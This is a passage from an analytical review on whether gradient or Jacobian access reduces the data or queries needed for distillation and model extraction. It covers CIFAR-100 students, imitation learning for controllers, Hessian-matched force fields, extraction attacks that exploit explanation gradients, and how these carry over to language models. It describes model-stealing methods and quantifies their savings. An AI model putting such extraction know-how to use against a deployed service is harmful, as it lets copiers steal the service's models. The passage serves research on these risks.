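When training uses labels, a student that also matches Jacobians on five images per class does as well as one trained without Jacobians on almost ten. With ten images per class, it does as well as one trained without them on about 21. The advantage then shrinks and eventually reverses. At 500 images per class, the student with Jacobians does only as well as one trained without them on about 280.

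An outsider who copies a model often has no true labels, so the right half of the table is closer to that situation. In that half, the benefit disappears by 100 images per class, and at 500 the Jacobian loss lowers accuracy by more than five percentage points. Srinivas and Fleuret report one accuracy for each setting and no spread between runs, so the gain of 1.51 points at 100 images per class is less certain than the gain of 6.42 points at five.

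The paper doesn't explain why matching Jacobians hurts when data is plentiful. One possible reason is that a four-layer student can't match both the outputs and the Jacobians of a nine-layer teacher, so fitting the Jacobians makes the outputs worse. With 500 images per class, the outputs may already show the student most of what it can learn about natural images, and much of the Jacobian describes how the teacher responds to changes that no natural image would show. The Jacobian loss hurt even without output matching, as the student reached 53.44% with labels and Jacobians, against 54.28% with labels alone. Reducing the weight on the Jacobian loss as the dataset grows should avoid most of the harm, since a weight of zero gives ordinary distillation.

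The saving also depends on whether one counts images, queries, numbers returned or computation. Srinivas and Fleuret matched only the Jacobian row for the correct class, so each image came with 100 logits and one row of 3,072 derivatives. With five images per class, or 500 in total, the teacher returns about 1.6 million numbers. A student trained without Jacobians needs about 1,000 images to perform equally well, and the teacher returns 100,000 numbers for them. The teacher does about the same amount of computation in both cases, because a gradient query takes about as much as two value queries. Jacobians therefore helped here only if images or queries were scarce.

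### The claim of one fifth of the data

Srinivas and Fleuret describe a larger saving, and conclude that they came close to full-data accuracy with a fifth of the data. Their student reached 52.43% accuracy with 100 images per class when trained on labels, outputs and Jacobians. A student trained on labels alone reached 54.28% with the full 500 images per class.

Most of that saving comes from ordinary distillation. With 100 images per class, training on labels alone gave 44.92% accuracy. Matching the teacher's outputs raised this to 50.92%, and adding Jacobians raised it to 52.43%, so output matching accounted for 6.0 of the 7.5 points gained. By the same interpolation as before, a student trained on labels alone would need about 280 images per class to equal ordinary distillation and about 365 to equal distillation with Jacobians. Output matching therefore cut the number of images needed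 by a factor of about 2.8, and Jacobian matching cut it by a further factor of about 1.3.

The teacher had also learned from all 500 labelled images per class. That doesn't matter to someone copying an existing model, but it means the whole procedure didn't reduce the amount of labelled data needed.

The savings were much smaller on the indoor scenes, with the ImageNet teacher. With ten images per class, adding Jacobians to labels and outputs raised accuracy from 27.13% to 28.25%, about as much as 6% more images would. The gain may have been small partly because the Jacobian loss was hard to reduce in this setting. In a separate comparison, matching at the shallowest layer gave 22.39% accuracy, while matching at the deepest layer, where the Jacobian loss barely fell, gave 20.03%, about the same as training on labels alone.

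### Fewer demonstrations for a controller

Derivatives are also useful when a student's outputs affect its later inputs, as in a robot's controller. A student that learns from an expert's demonstrations trains only on the states the expert visited. A small error takes it to a slightly different state, where it has no training data and may make a larger error. The expert's derivatives show how the expert would respond to such a deviation.

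*TaSIL* (Taylor series imitation learning; Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds the mismatch in derivatives to the usual imitation loss. Suppose a small disturbance of size $x$ to the expert's actions moves the expert's path by at most a constant times $x^{\nu}$. If $\nu$ is greater than 1, the paper's theory guarantees a similar path when the learner matches the expert's actions closely enough. If $\nu$ is between 1/2 and 1, the guarantee also requires matching first derivatives, and between 1/3 and 1/2 it requires matching second derivatives as well.

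With the required derivatives, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the student's path within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/\nu}$, ignoring logarithms. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 3 times as many demonstrations for $\nu=2$, 10 times as many for $\nu=1$ and 46 times as many for $\nu=0.6$. When $\nu\le 1$, the theory gives no guarantee for a student trained without derivatives. Without that comparison, these figures don't show how many demonstrations derivatives save.

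Results on an artificial system with ten state variables and an adjustable $\nu$ agreed with the theory. Each student learned from 20 demonstrations of 100 steps. Performance began to degrade when $\nu$ fell to around 1 for students trained without derivatives, 1/2 with first derivatives and 1/3 with second derivatives.

Pfrommer and colleagues then trained students to imitate experts controlling simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 376 state variables. The experts were neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. On all the difficult tasks, averaged over five runs, students that matched first derivatives performed better than ordinary imitation with the same number of demonstrations. The paper plots reward against the number of demonstrations but gives no overall figure for the data saved. Swimmer was the exception because its expert recovers so easily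 from disturbances that ordinary imitation came close to the expert's performance with every number of demonstrations tested, which left little data for derivative matching to save.

With derivatives, ordinary imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations also nearly matched or beat two methods that need more interaction with the expert. DAgger queries the expert for actions in the states that the student reaches. DART adds noise to the expert's actions so that the demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes.

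Finite differences gave much of this benefit without gradient queries. Two of the robots have 17 state variables and 6 controls, so the expert's Jacobian has 102 entries at each state. For both, one finite difference in a random direction worked as well as the full Jacobian, though it gives only six numbers per state. Each finite difference takes one extra value query. The ant, which has 111 state variables, and the humanoid needed more directions, and their results improved as the number rose towards 50.

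The guarantee also assumes that the expert is smooth. Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* that an expert may switch abruptly from one rule to another, and a student that misses the switch can become unstable. Their experts choose each action by solving an optimisation problem, which in a simple example with two state variables produces a controller made of 261 linear pieces. They replace such an expert with a smoothed version before imitating it, but someone copying another person's model can't do that. The robot experts from 2022 were ReLU networks, which aren't smooth either, yet matching their derivatives still helped.

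The 2024 paper's guarantee suggests why a rough estimate of the slopes can be enough when the expert is smooth. Suppose any small disturbance to the expert's actions moves its path by at most twice the size of the disturbance. The guarantee then allows an error of 0.125 in the Jacobian. If the student's actions are also within 0.001 of the expert's along the demonstrations, the student's path stays within 0.016 of the expert's. The guarantee has further conditions on smoothness and stability.

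### Hessians of molecular force fields

The strongest recent result comes from chemistry. A machine-learning force field is a network that predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions, much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. The forces are the negative gradient of the energy, so their Jacobian is the negative of the energy's matrix of second derivatives, called the energy Hessian. The Hessian describes how the force on each atom changes when any atom moves.

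Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields*, distilled large general-purpose force fields into small ones that specialise in one kind of molecule or material. The students learned from quantum-mechanical energies and forces and also matched the teacher's Hessians. The teacher was MACE-OFF (4.7 million parameters, trained mainly on about 951,000 structures) for the molecules in the first three rows below, and MACE-MP-0 (15.8 million parameters) for the materials. The students were GemNet-dT (0.67 million parameters) and PaiNN (1.0 million). The table shows the average error in the predicted forces, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å).

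| Kind of structure | Training structures | Teacher | GemNet-dT | GemNet-dT with Hessians | PaiNN | PaiNN with Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acids in water | 805 | 19.4 | 22.4 | 11.6 | 50.1 | 18.0 |
| Molecules with iodine | 11,171 | 15.3 | 23.4 | 14.7 | 51.2 | 23.7 |
| Single small molecules | 14,331 | 6.6 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 8.8 |
| Materials with a cubic symmetry | 9,725 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 11.8 | 21.9 | 15.5 |
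| Materials with yttrium | 30,436 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 21.3 | 55.5 | 25.7 |
| Materials chosen by band gap | 36,150 | 31.4 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 32.6 | 16.3 |

Hessians reduced the error in every row, and the gain persisted on the larger datasets, unlike on CIFAR-100. With 36,150 structures, they still reduced GemNet-dT's error by 29% and PaiNN's by half. The results for materials are slightly less reliable because the teacher's training data, unlike the students', included the test structures.

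Amin and colleagues compared students at fixed dataset sizes, so the amount of data saved depends on how quickly the error would fall with more structures. For the amino acids, training with Hessians reduced GemNet-dT's error by a factor of 1.93. Achieving the same reduction with data alone would take about 3.7 times as many structures if the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, or about 14 times as many if it falls with the fourth root.

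This method suits force fields better than photographs because the atoms in a simulated molecule move in small steps. A Hessian also contains far more numbers than the forces. The buckyball catcher, one of the larger molecules that Amin and colleagues studied, has 148 atoms, so each structure has 444 force components and a Hessian with 197,136 entries, about half of which are duplicates because the matrix is symmetric.

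Matching one randomly chosen row of the Hessian at each training step was enough. Using more rows didn't reliably reduce the error and sometimes raised it slightly. With one row, each training step took 1.6 times as long as in ordinary training for PaiNN and twice as long for GemNet-dT. But this saves computation only for the student, because Amin and colleagues computed the teacher's whole Hessian for every training structure in advance, then sampled different rows from it during training. For the buckyball catcher, computing the teacher's Hessian takes 444 backward passes per structure, or about 266,000 for the 600 training structures.

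Gradient access to the teacher wasn't essential here either. In a test on the amino acids, Amin and colleagues estimated the teacher's Hessians by moving atoms slightly and recording how the forces changed. The student's final force error was almost the same as with exact derivatives.

#### Failures and sensitivity to the loss weight

Hessian matching sometimes made a student's forces or energies less accurate. On the buckyball catcher, it raised the force error of a third student, eSCN, from 8.4 to 9.9 meV/Å but roughly halved its energy error. For GemNet-T, a student that computes forces by differentiating its predicted energy, Hessian matching improved the forces but sometimes made the energies worse. On single small molecules, its energy error rose from 3.8 to 6.8 meV per atom. Amin and colleagues suspect that the large weight on the Hessian loss left the energy loss with too little influence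 on training.

The teacher's quality also mattered in one case, when GemNet-dT was trained to model a double-walled carbon nanotube. Matching the Hessians of a teacher with 40 million parameters left GemNet-dT's force error unchanged at 14.3 meV/Å, but matching those of a related teacher with 220 million parameters reduced it to 10.6 meV/Å.

Amin and colleagues recommend tuning the weight on the Hessian loss for each dataset. On the amino acids, raising it from 10 to 400 reduced GemNet-dT's validation error from 20.2 to 12.3 meV/Å, but at 1,000 the error rose again to 13.7. On single small molecules, the smallest GemNet-dT students gained least from Hessians, the reverse of the pattern in the random-feature model. Students trained without Hessians stopped improving beyond 0.28 million parameters, while those trained with them kept improving up to 2.3 million, the largest size tested.

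#### True labels and fidelity

Amin and colleagues also tried ordinary distillation, in which the teacher's forces replaced the true ones. For single small molecules, this raised GemNet-dT's error from 11.3 to 14.2 meV/Å, while training on Hessians and the true forces reduced it to 6.3. PaiNN's error stayed at 25.0 with the teacher's forces and fell to 8.8 with Hessians. The results for molecules with iodine were similar.

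This comparison favours Hessians because true forces were available for every training structure. Replacing those forces with the teacher's predictions introduces the teacher's errors and adds no new information at those structures, whereas the teacher's Hessians do. A copier without true labels would need a different experiment, comparing training on the teacher's forces alone with training on its forces and Hessians together.

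Because all these students had the true labels, it is more informative to compare derivative matching with matching the teacher's hidden features. On the amino acids, matching the features in the teacher's last layer reduced GemNet-dT's force error only from 22.4 to 20.7 meV/Å, while matching Hessians reduced it to 11.6.

The scores measure accuracy on the task, not how closely a student matches the teacher. GemNet-dT's error of 11.6 is well below the teacher's 19.4, so its forces can't be a close copy of the teacher's. Amin and colleagues halved the weight on the Hessian loss once a student's validation loss fell below the teacher's, so that the teacher's errors wouldn't limit the student. The experiment shows that a teacher's slopes can help a student learn a task, but not how much they help it copy the teacher.

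### How closely output matching copies slopes

A student that learns only from outputs might reproduce the teacher's derivatives anyway, which would leave little for a Jacobian loss to add. Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026), in *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, checked this for SDXL-Lightning, which generates an image in 4 steps. Its developers distilled it without a loss on derivatives from SDXL-Base, which took 20 steps in this test.

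The researchers gave both models the same 100 prompts and the same random noise. They compared the models' outputs, which are compressed representations of images, and the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the prompt's numerical encoding. For each prompt, they compared the derivatives using ten random projections of the Jacobian. Each gap is divided by the size of the student's own output or Jacobian. A perfect copy scores zero, and two unrelated vectors of equal length would typically score about 1.4.

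For a photograph of a boy in a red jacket, the output gap was 0.67 and the Jacobian gap was 1.03. For a cartoon of a child flying a kite, the output gap was 0.92, but the Jacobian gap was 182.5. A Jacobian gap that large is possible only if the teacher's slopes were at least roughly 180 times as steep as the student's. The teacher may have been extremely sensitive to that prompt, in which case a student would gain little by copying its slopes.

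Those two prompts are extreme, but the pattern also appears in the averages. Over all 100 prompts, the average output gap was 0.75 and the average Jacobian gap was 25.09. Removing 16 outliers left the output gap unchanged and reduced the Jacobian gap to 3.27. With outliers included, the output gap was similar for photograph prompts (0.66) and cinematic scene prompts (0.70), but the Jacobian gap was 1.75 for photographs and 31.34 for cinematic scenes.

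An output gap of 0.75 is far from a close copy, so part of the error in the slopes may come from errors in the outputs. But even nearly perfect outputs wouldn't guarantee good slopes, as Meidler and colleagues show with a simple example. Let the teacher be $T(x)=x$ and the student be

$$S(x)=x+\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$$

The student's output differs from the teacher's by at most $\varepsilon$ at every input, but its slope differs by up to $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these bounds are 0.01 and 100.

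## How many queries has gradient access saved in model-extraction tests?

In most of the distillation experiments above, the researchers had the teacher and could compute any derivative. An outsider gets only what the interface returns. Interfaces that return gradients have done so mainly to explain decisions, such as why a model recommended a diagnosis or rejected a job application. A common form of explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that mattered most. The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) describes deployed models that return an explanation with each decision, for reliability, fairness and compliance with data rules.

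How much a copier can learn from an explanation depends on the type of explanation. Some saliency maps show only the absolute values of the derivatives, so a map of (2, 3) fits four different gradients, because each number could be positive or negative. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, score how much each input feature contributed to a decision. *Cutpurse* (2026) points out that these scores don't give a direction in input space, as a gradient does.

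### The 2018 experiment

In 2018, Milli and colleagues ran their tests on networks they had trained themselves, which stood in for a hypothetical explanation service. They trained the teacher networks on 50,000 labelled images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. To train the students, they drew queries at random from another 10,000 images and did not use the true labels. They measured the students' accuracy on a further 10,000 images.

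The MNIST teachers were a one-layer classifier, a network with one hidden layer, and a small convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 teachers were the same convolutional network and two deeper image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18. In the main tests, each student had its teacher's architecture. One version of the student trained only on the teacher's outputs, and another also matched the teacher's input gradients.

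Copying the one-layer classifier took a single gradient query, compared with about 1,000 value queries. The convolutional student on MNIST reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 value queries. On CIFAR-10, copying the convolutional network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 value queries. Gradients saved proportionally fewer queries with the bigger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, reaching 75% accuracy took about a tenth as many queries with gradients as with values.

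For the convolutional network, gradient access reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 100 on both datasets, so Milli and colleagues concluded that the saving depends more on the model's complexity than on the task's difficulty. They report all of these savings as powers of ten, so the figures are rough.

### The saving in numbers and arithmetic

Milli and colleagues don't specify whether a gradient query returned the gradient for one class or for all ten. The result for the one-layer classifier implies all ten, because that model has 7,840 weights and the gradient for one class contains only 784 numbers, too few to determine the rest.

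On that assumption, a gradient query returns 7,850 numbers for MNIST and 30,730 for CIFAR-10, including the ten output values, while a value query returns only those ten. A gradient query's one forward pass and ten backward passes take about as much arithmetic as 11 value queries. The table shows the savings counted in each of these ways.

| Teacher | Reduction in queries | Numbers received, relative to value queries | Teacher's arithmetic, relative to value queries |
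|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer, MNIST | 1,000 times | 0.8 times | 0.01 times |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 100 times | 8 times | 0.1 times |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 100 times | 31 times | 0.1 times |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | 307 times | 1.1 times |

With gradient access, the copier made a hundredth as many queries to the MNIST convolutional network but received 78,500 numbers instead of 10,000. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, the copier received about 300 times as many numbers as it did without gradients, and the teacher did slightly more arithmetic. If each query to these two networks had returned the gradient for only one class, the copier would still have received about 31 times as many numbers as without gradients, but the teacher would have done a fifth as much arithmetic.

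Even a tenfold saving is much larger than what Srinivas and Fleuret found on CIFAR-100, where using Jacobians cut the number of images needed by about half at best. Their student was much shallower than its teacher, while a student with the same architecture as its teacher can in principle match every slope exactly.

### Smoothed gradients, wrong architectures and random inputs

An explanation service might process its gradients before returning them. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients from several randomly noised copies of an image to give a cleaner map. Milli and colleagues used ten noisy copies per query and found practically no difference in extraction results from using raw gradients.

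Part of the reason is that an average of gradients is still a gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big]=\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the slope of a blurred version of the teacher. Blurring doesn't change a linear function. The MNIST test used noise with a standard deviation 1,000 times that of the images, because this setting gave the clearest maps. Surprisingly, students learned very well from gradients averaged over inputs that were almost entirely noise. Milli and colleagues expect that even more smoothing would eventually make the copies worse.

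The saving was less reliable when the student's architecture differed from the teacher's, which an outsider may not know. When a network with a hidden layer copied the one-layer classifier, gradients still reduced the number of queries by a factor of 100. When a one-layer student copied a teacher with a hidden layer, the reduction was only by a factor of about 10, and only at first. This makes sense because a one-layer student's logits have the same slopes at every input, so they can't match a teacher whose slopes vary.

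The results for the larger networks are harder to explain. Gradients cut the number of queries tenfold when VGG11 copied ResNet-18, but helped very little when ResNet-18 copied VGG11. Milli and colleagues suggest that gradients help more when the student is more complex than the teacher, but they can't say which of these two networks is more complex. This is a serious limitation for an outsider, since the deeper networks are closer to what a company would sell.

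A copier without suitable images may have to query with random noise. With Gaussian noise as queries, the gap between gradient and value queries widened. On MNIST, the convolutional student reached 84% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but only 71% with 10,000 value queries. On CIFAR-10, it reached 50% with 10 gradient queries and 11% with 10,000 value queries, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. This is probably because the teacher's outputs change little from one noise image to the next, while each gradient still shows how the output depends on every pixel.

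### A stronger baseline without gradients

When Milli and colleagues trained students on outputs alone, they used only the images they had queried. But a copier with many suitable images can also learn from the ones it doesn't query. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with MixMatch, a method that also trains the student on predicted labels for unlabelled images. The copier had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, without labels, and could query the teacher's outputs on a few of them.

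| Value queries | Accuracy, queried images only | Accuracy with MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% |

With 250 queries, the MixMatch student did better than the ordinary student did with 4,000, so unlabelled images cut the queries needed by a factor of more than 16 without any gradients. This reduction is at least as large as the one from gradients for VGG11 and ResNet-18, though the comparison is loose because the networks differ. Neither experiment combined the two methods, so gradients might save further queries when added to MixMatch, or they might provide much of the same information.

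### Copying a model without any images

In data-free extraction, the copier has no images and trains a second network, a generator, to make them. The generator learns to produce inputs on which the teacher and student disagree, and the student then learns to agree with the teacher on those inputs. To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how the disagreement $\ell$ changes with the input:

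$$\nabla_x\,\ell = J_T^\top\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial T}+J_S^\top\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S}$$

The copier can compute everything here except the teacher's Jacobian, $J_T$. Earlier methods estimated the whole gradient by finite differences. One of them, DFME, used a single random direction for each generated image. For CIFAR-10 images, the cosine between such a direction and the true gradient is typically about 0.02.

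In *MEGEX*, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) replaced estimated gradients with true ones. They assumed a service that returns the gradient of each class's probability with respect to the input. The generator used these gradients, but the student still trained only on outputs. The experiment therefore measured how much gradients help choose queries and didn't test gradient matching.

The table shows the average CIFAR-10 accuracy of the student, an 18-layer ResNet, over five runs. The teacher, a 34-layer ResNet, had an accuracy of 95.5%.

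| Queries | With estimated gradients (DFME) | With true gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 million | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 20 million | 80.6% | 92.3% |

With true gradients, 1 million queries gave about the same accuracy as 10 million with estimated gradients, a saving of a little under 10 times. But DFME's developers had reported 88.1% accuracy at 20 million queries, well above the 80.6% in this test. Miura and colleagues exceeded 88.1% with half as many queries, so by that comparison the saving is at least twofold. Very little of the saving comes from skipping finite differences, because they made up only one in seven of DFME's queries. Most of it must come from better-chosen inputs.

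The benefit disappeared in other settings. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, both methods reached 92.5% after 2 million queries. Miura and colleagues suspect the task was too easy to show a difference. When they used KL divergence as the loss on CIFAR-10, both methods reached only 72.1% after 20 million queries. They attribute this to vanishing gradients, because an exact gradient close to zero is of little use to the generator. The better results came from a loss on logits reconstructed from the probabilities.

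Having real images mattered far more than having gradients. The MixMatch student reached 93.29% accuracy with 4,000 value queries, slightly higher than the data-free student reached with true gradients and 20 million queries. The two students' teachers had different architectures but nearly the same accuracy.

### Methods that only estimate gradients

Papers often describe an extraction method as gradient-based even when the teacher returns no gradients. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) puts models that expose gradients in the same category as models whose gradients an outsider can estimate. Estimation takes extra value queries, so counting the queries saved requires separating the two cases.

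Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, a method from 2017, uses the Jacobian of the student, which the copier already has. The copier starts with a few inputs, uses this Jacobian to alter them into new ones, and queries the teacher on the results. The method is still a standard test, for example in *DeepTracer* (2025), which studies watermarks for tracing stolen models. The teacher answers only value queries, so results with this method don't measure the benefit of gradient access, though its name may suggest otherwise.

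#### Slopes of image regions

In *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024), Zhao, Deng and colleagues estimated the teacher's gradients from its outputs and trained the student to match them. To avoid a separate query for every pixel, they divided each image into regions of similar pixels and measured how the output changed when they slightly altered a whole region. They kept only the largest estimated gradients and compared them with the student's gradients averaged over the same regions. This took about 13 queries per image.

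In one test, the target was a 34-layer ResNet that recognises 200 bird species with 77.1% accuracy. The copy reached 55.47% accuracy with 10,000 real images and 132,000 queries. The most query-efficient data-free method, which also received 10,000 real images to guide its generator, reached 53.12% with 459,000 queries.

Region slopes did not save queries compared with plain copying, however. Zhao and colleagues also ran the bird test with a teacher that returned only its top class and its confidence in that class. Plain copying reached 25.92% accuracy with 20,000 images and one query per image. The region method reached 25.42% with 10,000 images and 132,000 queries. It used half as many images but more than six times as many queries, which is worthwhile only if images are harder to get than answers.

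With true gradient access, a copier could compute the average slope in every region from one gradient query per image. This would remove most of the extra queries, so the copier would need about one-thirteenth as many as when it estimates the slopes.

The choice of regions also had a large effect. With the full probabilities available, a method that divided images into many more regions raised accuracy from 55.47% to 59.33%, but used 1.87 million queries. Dividing the images into a square grid took 2.7 million queries and gave only 19.09%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the grid, which does not account for texture and colour. The result shows that poorly estimated gradients can make a copy much less accurate.

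#### Explanations of graph classifiers

Services may return much less than a gradient. In *Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?*, Nimase, Li and colleagues (2026) expect companies to disclose as little as transparency rules allow. They studied models that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The teacher returned only a label and a mask showing which part of the graph mattered most.

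Nimase and colleagues search for pairs of similar graphs that the teacher labels differently, since such pairs show where its decision changes. They estimate each edge's influence by adding or removing edges at random and observing the teacher's labels. The explanation highlights part of the graph, and they test only edges in or near that part. For a typical molecule with 18 atoms, they calculate that this leaves 40 of the 153 candidate edges and reduces the queries in each round of the search from about 1,530 to 400.

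These copies had higher fidelity than copies trained on the same number of randomly chosen graphs. The largest gain was on Tox21, a set of molecules tested for toxicity, where fidelity rose from 60.7% to 92.9%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 graphs, which would make the gain about nine graphs. On NCI1, another set of molecules, fidelity rose only from 94.3% to 96.0%.

These comparisons don't show a saving in queries, because a randomly chosen graph takes one query and the search can take hundreds. They also don't show how much the explanation itself helped, because the version without it was so slow that Nimase and colleagues still lacked full results after a week.

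### Do gradients raise the limit on fidelity?

Most of the tests above measured accuracy, but a copier may want a student that also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues argue that training on a teacher's outputs can't fully achieve this, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Two students trained on the same data can therefore make different predictions, and where they disagree, at least one must differ from the teacher.

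They measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, by training copies ten times and comparing their predictions. With different starting weights and data orders, the copies agreed on 93.4% of test images. Fixing both raised agreement only to 93.7%, because parallel calculations on graphics chips can still vary slightly from run to run. When both differed, agreement was only 67.1% on images altered to mislead the teacher and 60.2% on random noise.

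Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even a copier with the teacher's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity in this setting. This limit is specific to the task and training method. On SVHN, their MixMatch students reached 97.61% fidelity with 4,000 queries.

High fidelity on ordinary images is also a poor measure of how much a student learned from its teacher, because two good classifiers are both usually right and so agree on most images. In another of their tests, the teacher had learned from a billion Instagram images. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for 1.3 million ImageNet photographs had a fidelity of 96.24%, based on the top five guesses. A student with the same architecture scored 95.11% after training on ImageNet's own labels, without ever querying the teacher.

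Gradients could raise the limit, because students that fit both the teacher's outputs and its gradients should have less room to differ. On Fashion-MNIST, a value query gives ten outputs at one image, and the full Jacobian adds 7,840 slopes. The benefit might be greatest on altered images, because slopes predict how the teacher responds to small changes. But gradients can't remove the limit, because they don't determine a student's outputs between the training points.

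The accuracies that Miura and colleagues report are enough to show that gradient access can improve fidelity. On CIFAR-10, their teacher was right on 95.5% of test images and the student with true gradients on 92.3%, so both were right, and agreed, on at least 87.8%. The student with estimated gradients was right on 80.6%, so it disagreed with the teacher on at least 14.9% and agreed on at most 85.1%. True gradients therefore raised fidelity by at least 2.7 percentage points. But the student with estimated gradients was far from any limit set by randomness, and these accuracies would not establish a gain if it had reached the 88.1% reported in the DFME paper.

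The evidence on estimated slopes is mixed. With 20,000 bird images and full probabilities, Zhao and colleagues' student agreed with the teacher on 67.48% of test images, compared with 58.44% for the best data-free method. They also altered images to mislead the student and checked whether the same images misled the teacher, which depends partly on how similar the two networks' slopes are. The success rate was between 38.21% and 39.68%, depending on how they altered the images, and was never more than 0.4 percentage points above the best competing method. The student copied more of the teacher's predictions, but its slopes may have been hardly any closer to the teacher's.

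A direct test would repeat the Fashion-MNIST experiment with students that also match the teacher's gradients, and check whether students with different random starts agree more often. Milli and colleagues trained such students but measured only their accuracy.

### The size of the teachers

The tests with true gradients all used small teachers by current standards. *SoK* (2026), an overview of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, covers the experiments of Milli and colleagues and of Miura and colleagues. The largest teacher in either set of experiments was the 34-layer ResNet, with about 21 million weights. Every teacher sorted small images into ten classes, so its full Jacobian had only ten rows. The saving also shrank from about 1,000-fold to 10-fold as the teachers became more complex, so it is risky to apply the hundredfold figure to larger models.

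## What changes when the teacher is a language model?

The image classifiers in these tests take pixel values, which can change by any small amount, but a language model takes tokens, which can't. The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a vector of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Every later step is arithmetic on those numbers, so software can differentiate the outputs with respect to the vectors instead of the tokens.

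Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed such derivatives for several open models, including Llama 3.2 3B. In that model, each embedding vector has 3,072 numbers, as does the final hidden state, from which the model calculates its logits. The Jacobian from the input to that state therefore has one 3,072 × 3,072 block per input token.

### Embedding coordinates differ between models

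Image classifiers can share the same pixel inputs, but each language model learns its own embeddings, so the 17th number in one model's embedding vector need not correspond to the 17th number in another's. Suppose one model embeds "good" as (1, 0) and "bad" as (0, 1), and returns $2x_1-x_2$. A second model embeds "good" as (0, 1) and "bad" as (1, 0), and returns $-x_1+2x_2$. Both return 2 for "good" and −1 for "bad", but their gradients with respect to the embedding are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). If the second model kept its embeddings and learned to match the first one's gradient, it would return −1 for "good" and 2 for "bad".

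The simplest solution is to give the student a copy of the teacher's embedding table and keep it frozen during training. This requires access to the table, and the student's embedding vectors must have the same dimension as the teacher's.

A copier could also translate the gradients. If a matrix $M$ turns the student's embedding vectors into the teacher's, then by the chain rule the teacher's gradient $g$ becomes $M^\top g$ in the student's coordinates. In the example, $M$ swaps the two numbers, but real embedding tables contain tens of thousands of vectors, and a single matrix will usually fit them only roughly. In *KDFP*, Swift and Psounis (2026) learn such a matrix during distillation because the hidden states of a separately pretrained student often lie in a different space from the teacher's. They use it to match hidden states rather than gradients.

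A third option is to take derivatives with respect to the vocabulary. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each input position as a list of weights, one per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 for the rest. The model's input is the weighted sum of the embedding vectors, so the derivative with respect to the weight of token $v$ is $e_v\cdot g$, where $e_v$ is that token's embedding vector. In the example, this gives 2 for "good" and −1 for "bad" in both models. The paper uses the weights to add noise, but the same construction would make gradients comparable between models of any width.

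Matching derivatives works only if the teacher and student share a vocabulary. If the teacher's tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the student's splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", the teacher's derivative for "un" has no counterpart in the student.

### Slopes between words

Text occupies isolated points in embedding space, and ordinary training visits only those points. A model's outputs on text therefore don't determine its slopes. Let $o$ be the weight on some token, which is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it isn't. The functions $o$ and $o^2$ are equal at both 0 and 1, but their slopes at 1 are 1 and 2. A student could match its teacher's outputs on every possible text and still have the wrong Jacobian everywhere.

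Gradients also poorly predict the effect of replacing one token with another. The first-order estimate of the change in output from replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is $(e_b-e_a)\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient at the embedding $e_a$, but the two embeddings may be much too far apart for this estimate to be accurate. For example, suppose the output is $o^2$, where $o$ is 1 if a token is present and 0 if it is removed. Removing the token changes the output by −1, but the slope at $o=1$ predicts a change of −2.

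With an image model, a copier can replace gradient queries with finite differences, though this takes more value queries. A text interface accepts only whole tokens, so the copier can't make the small input changes that finite differences require. Embedding gradients would therefore give an outsider new information, but about inputs that no text can produce. That information helps the copier only if slopes at those points also reflect how the teacher handles text.

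### The rank of the logit Jacobian

A language model's Jacobian is far larger than an image classifier's, because the model returns a full set of logits at every position in the text. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and gives vocabulary sizes from 128,256 tokens, for Llama, to 262,144. For a text of 1,000 tokens, Llama 3.2 3B takes about 3 million numbers as input and returns about 128 million logits, so the full Jacobian has roughly $4\times10^{14}$ entries. About half of these are zero, because a token can't affect the outputs at earlier positions.

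The rest of the matrix is highly redundant. At each position, the model computes its logits $z$ by multiplying the final hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token and one column per hidden number. So

$$z=Wh,\qquad J_z=W\,J_h$$

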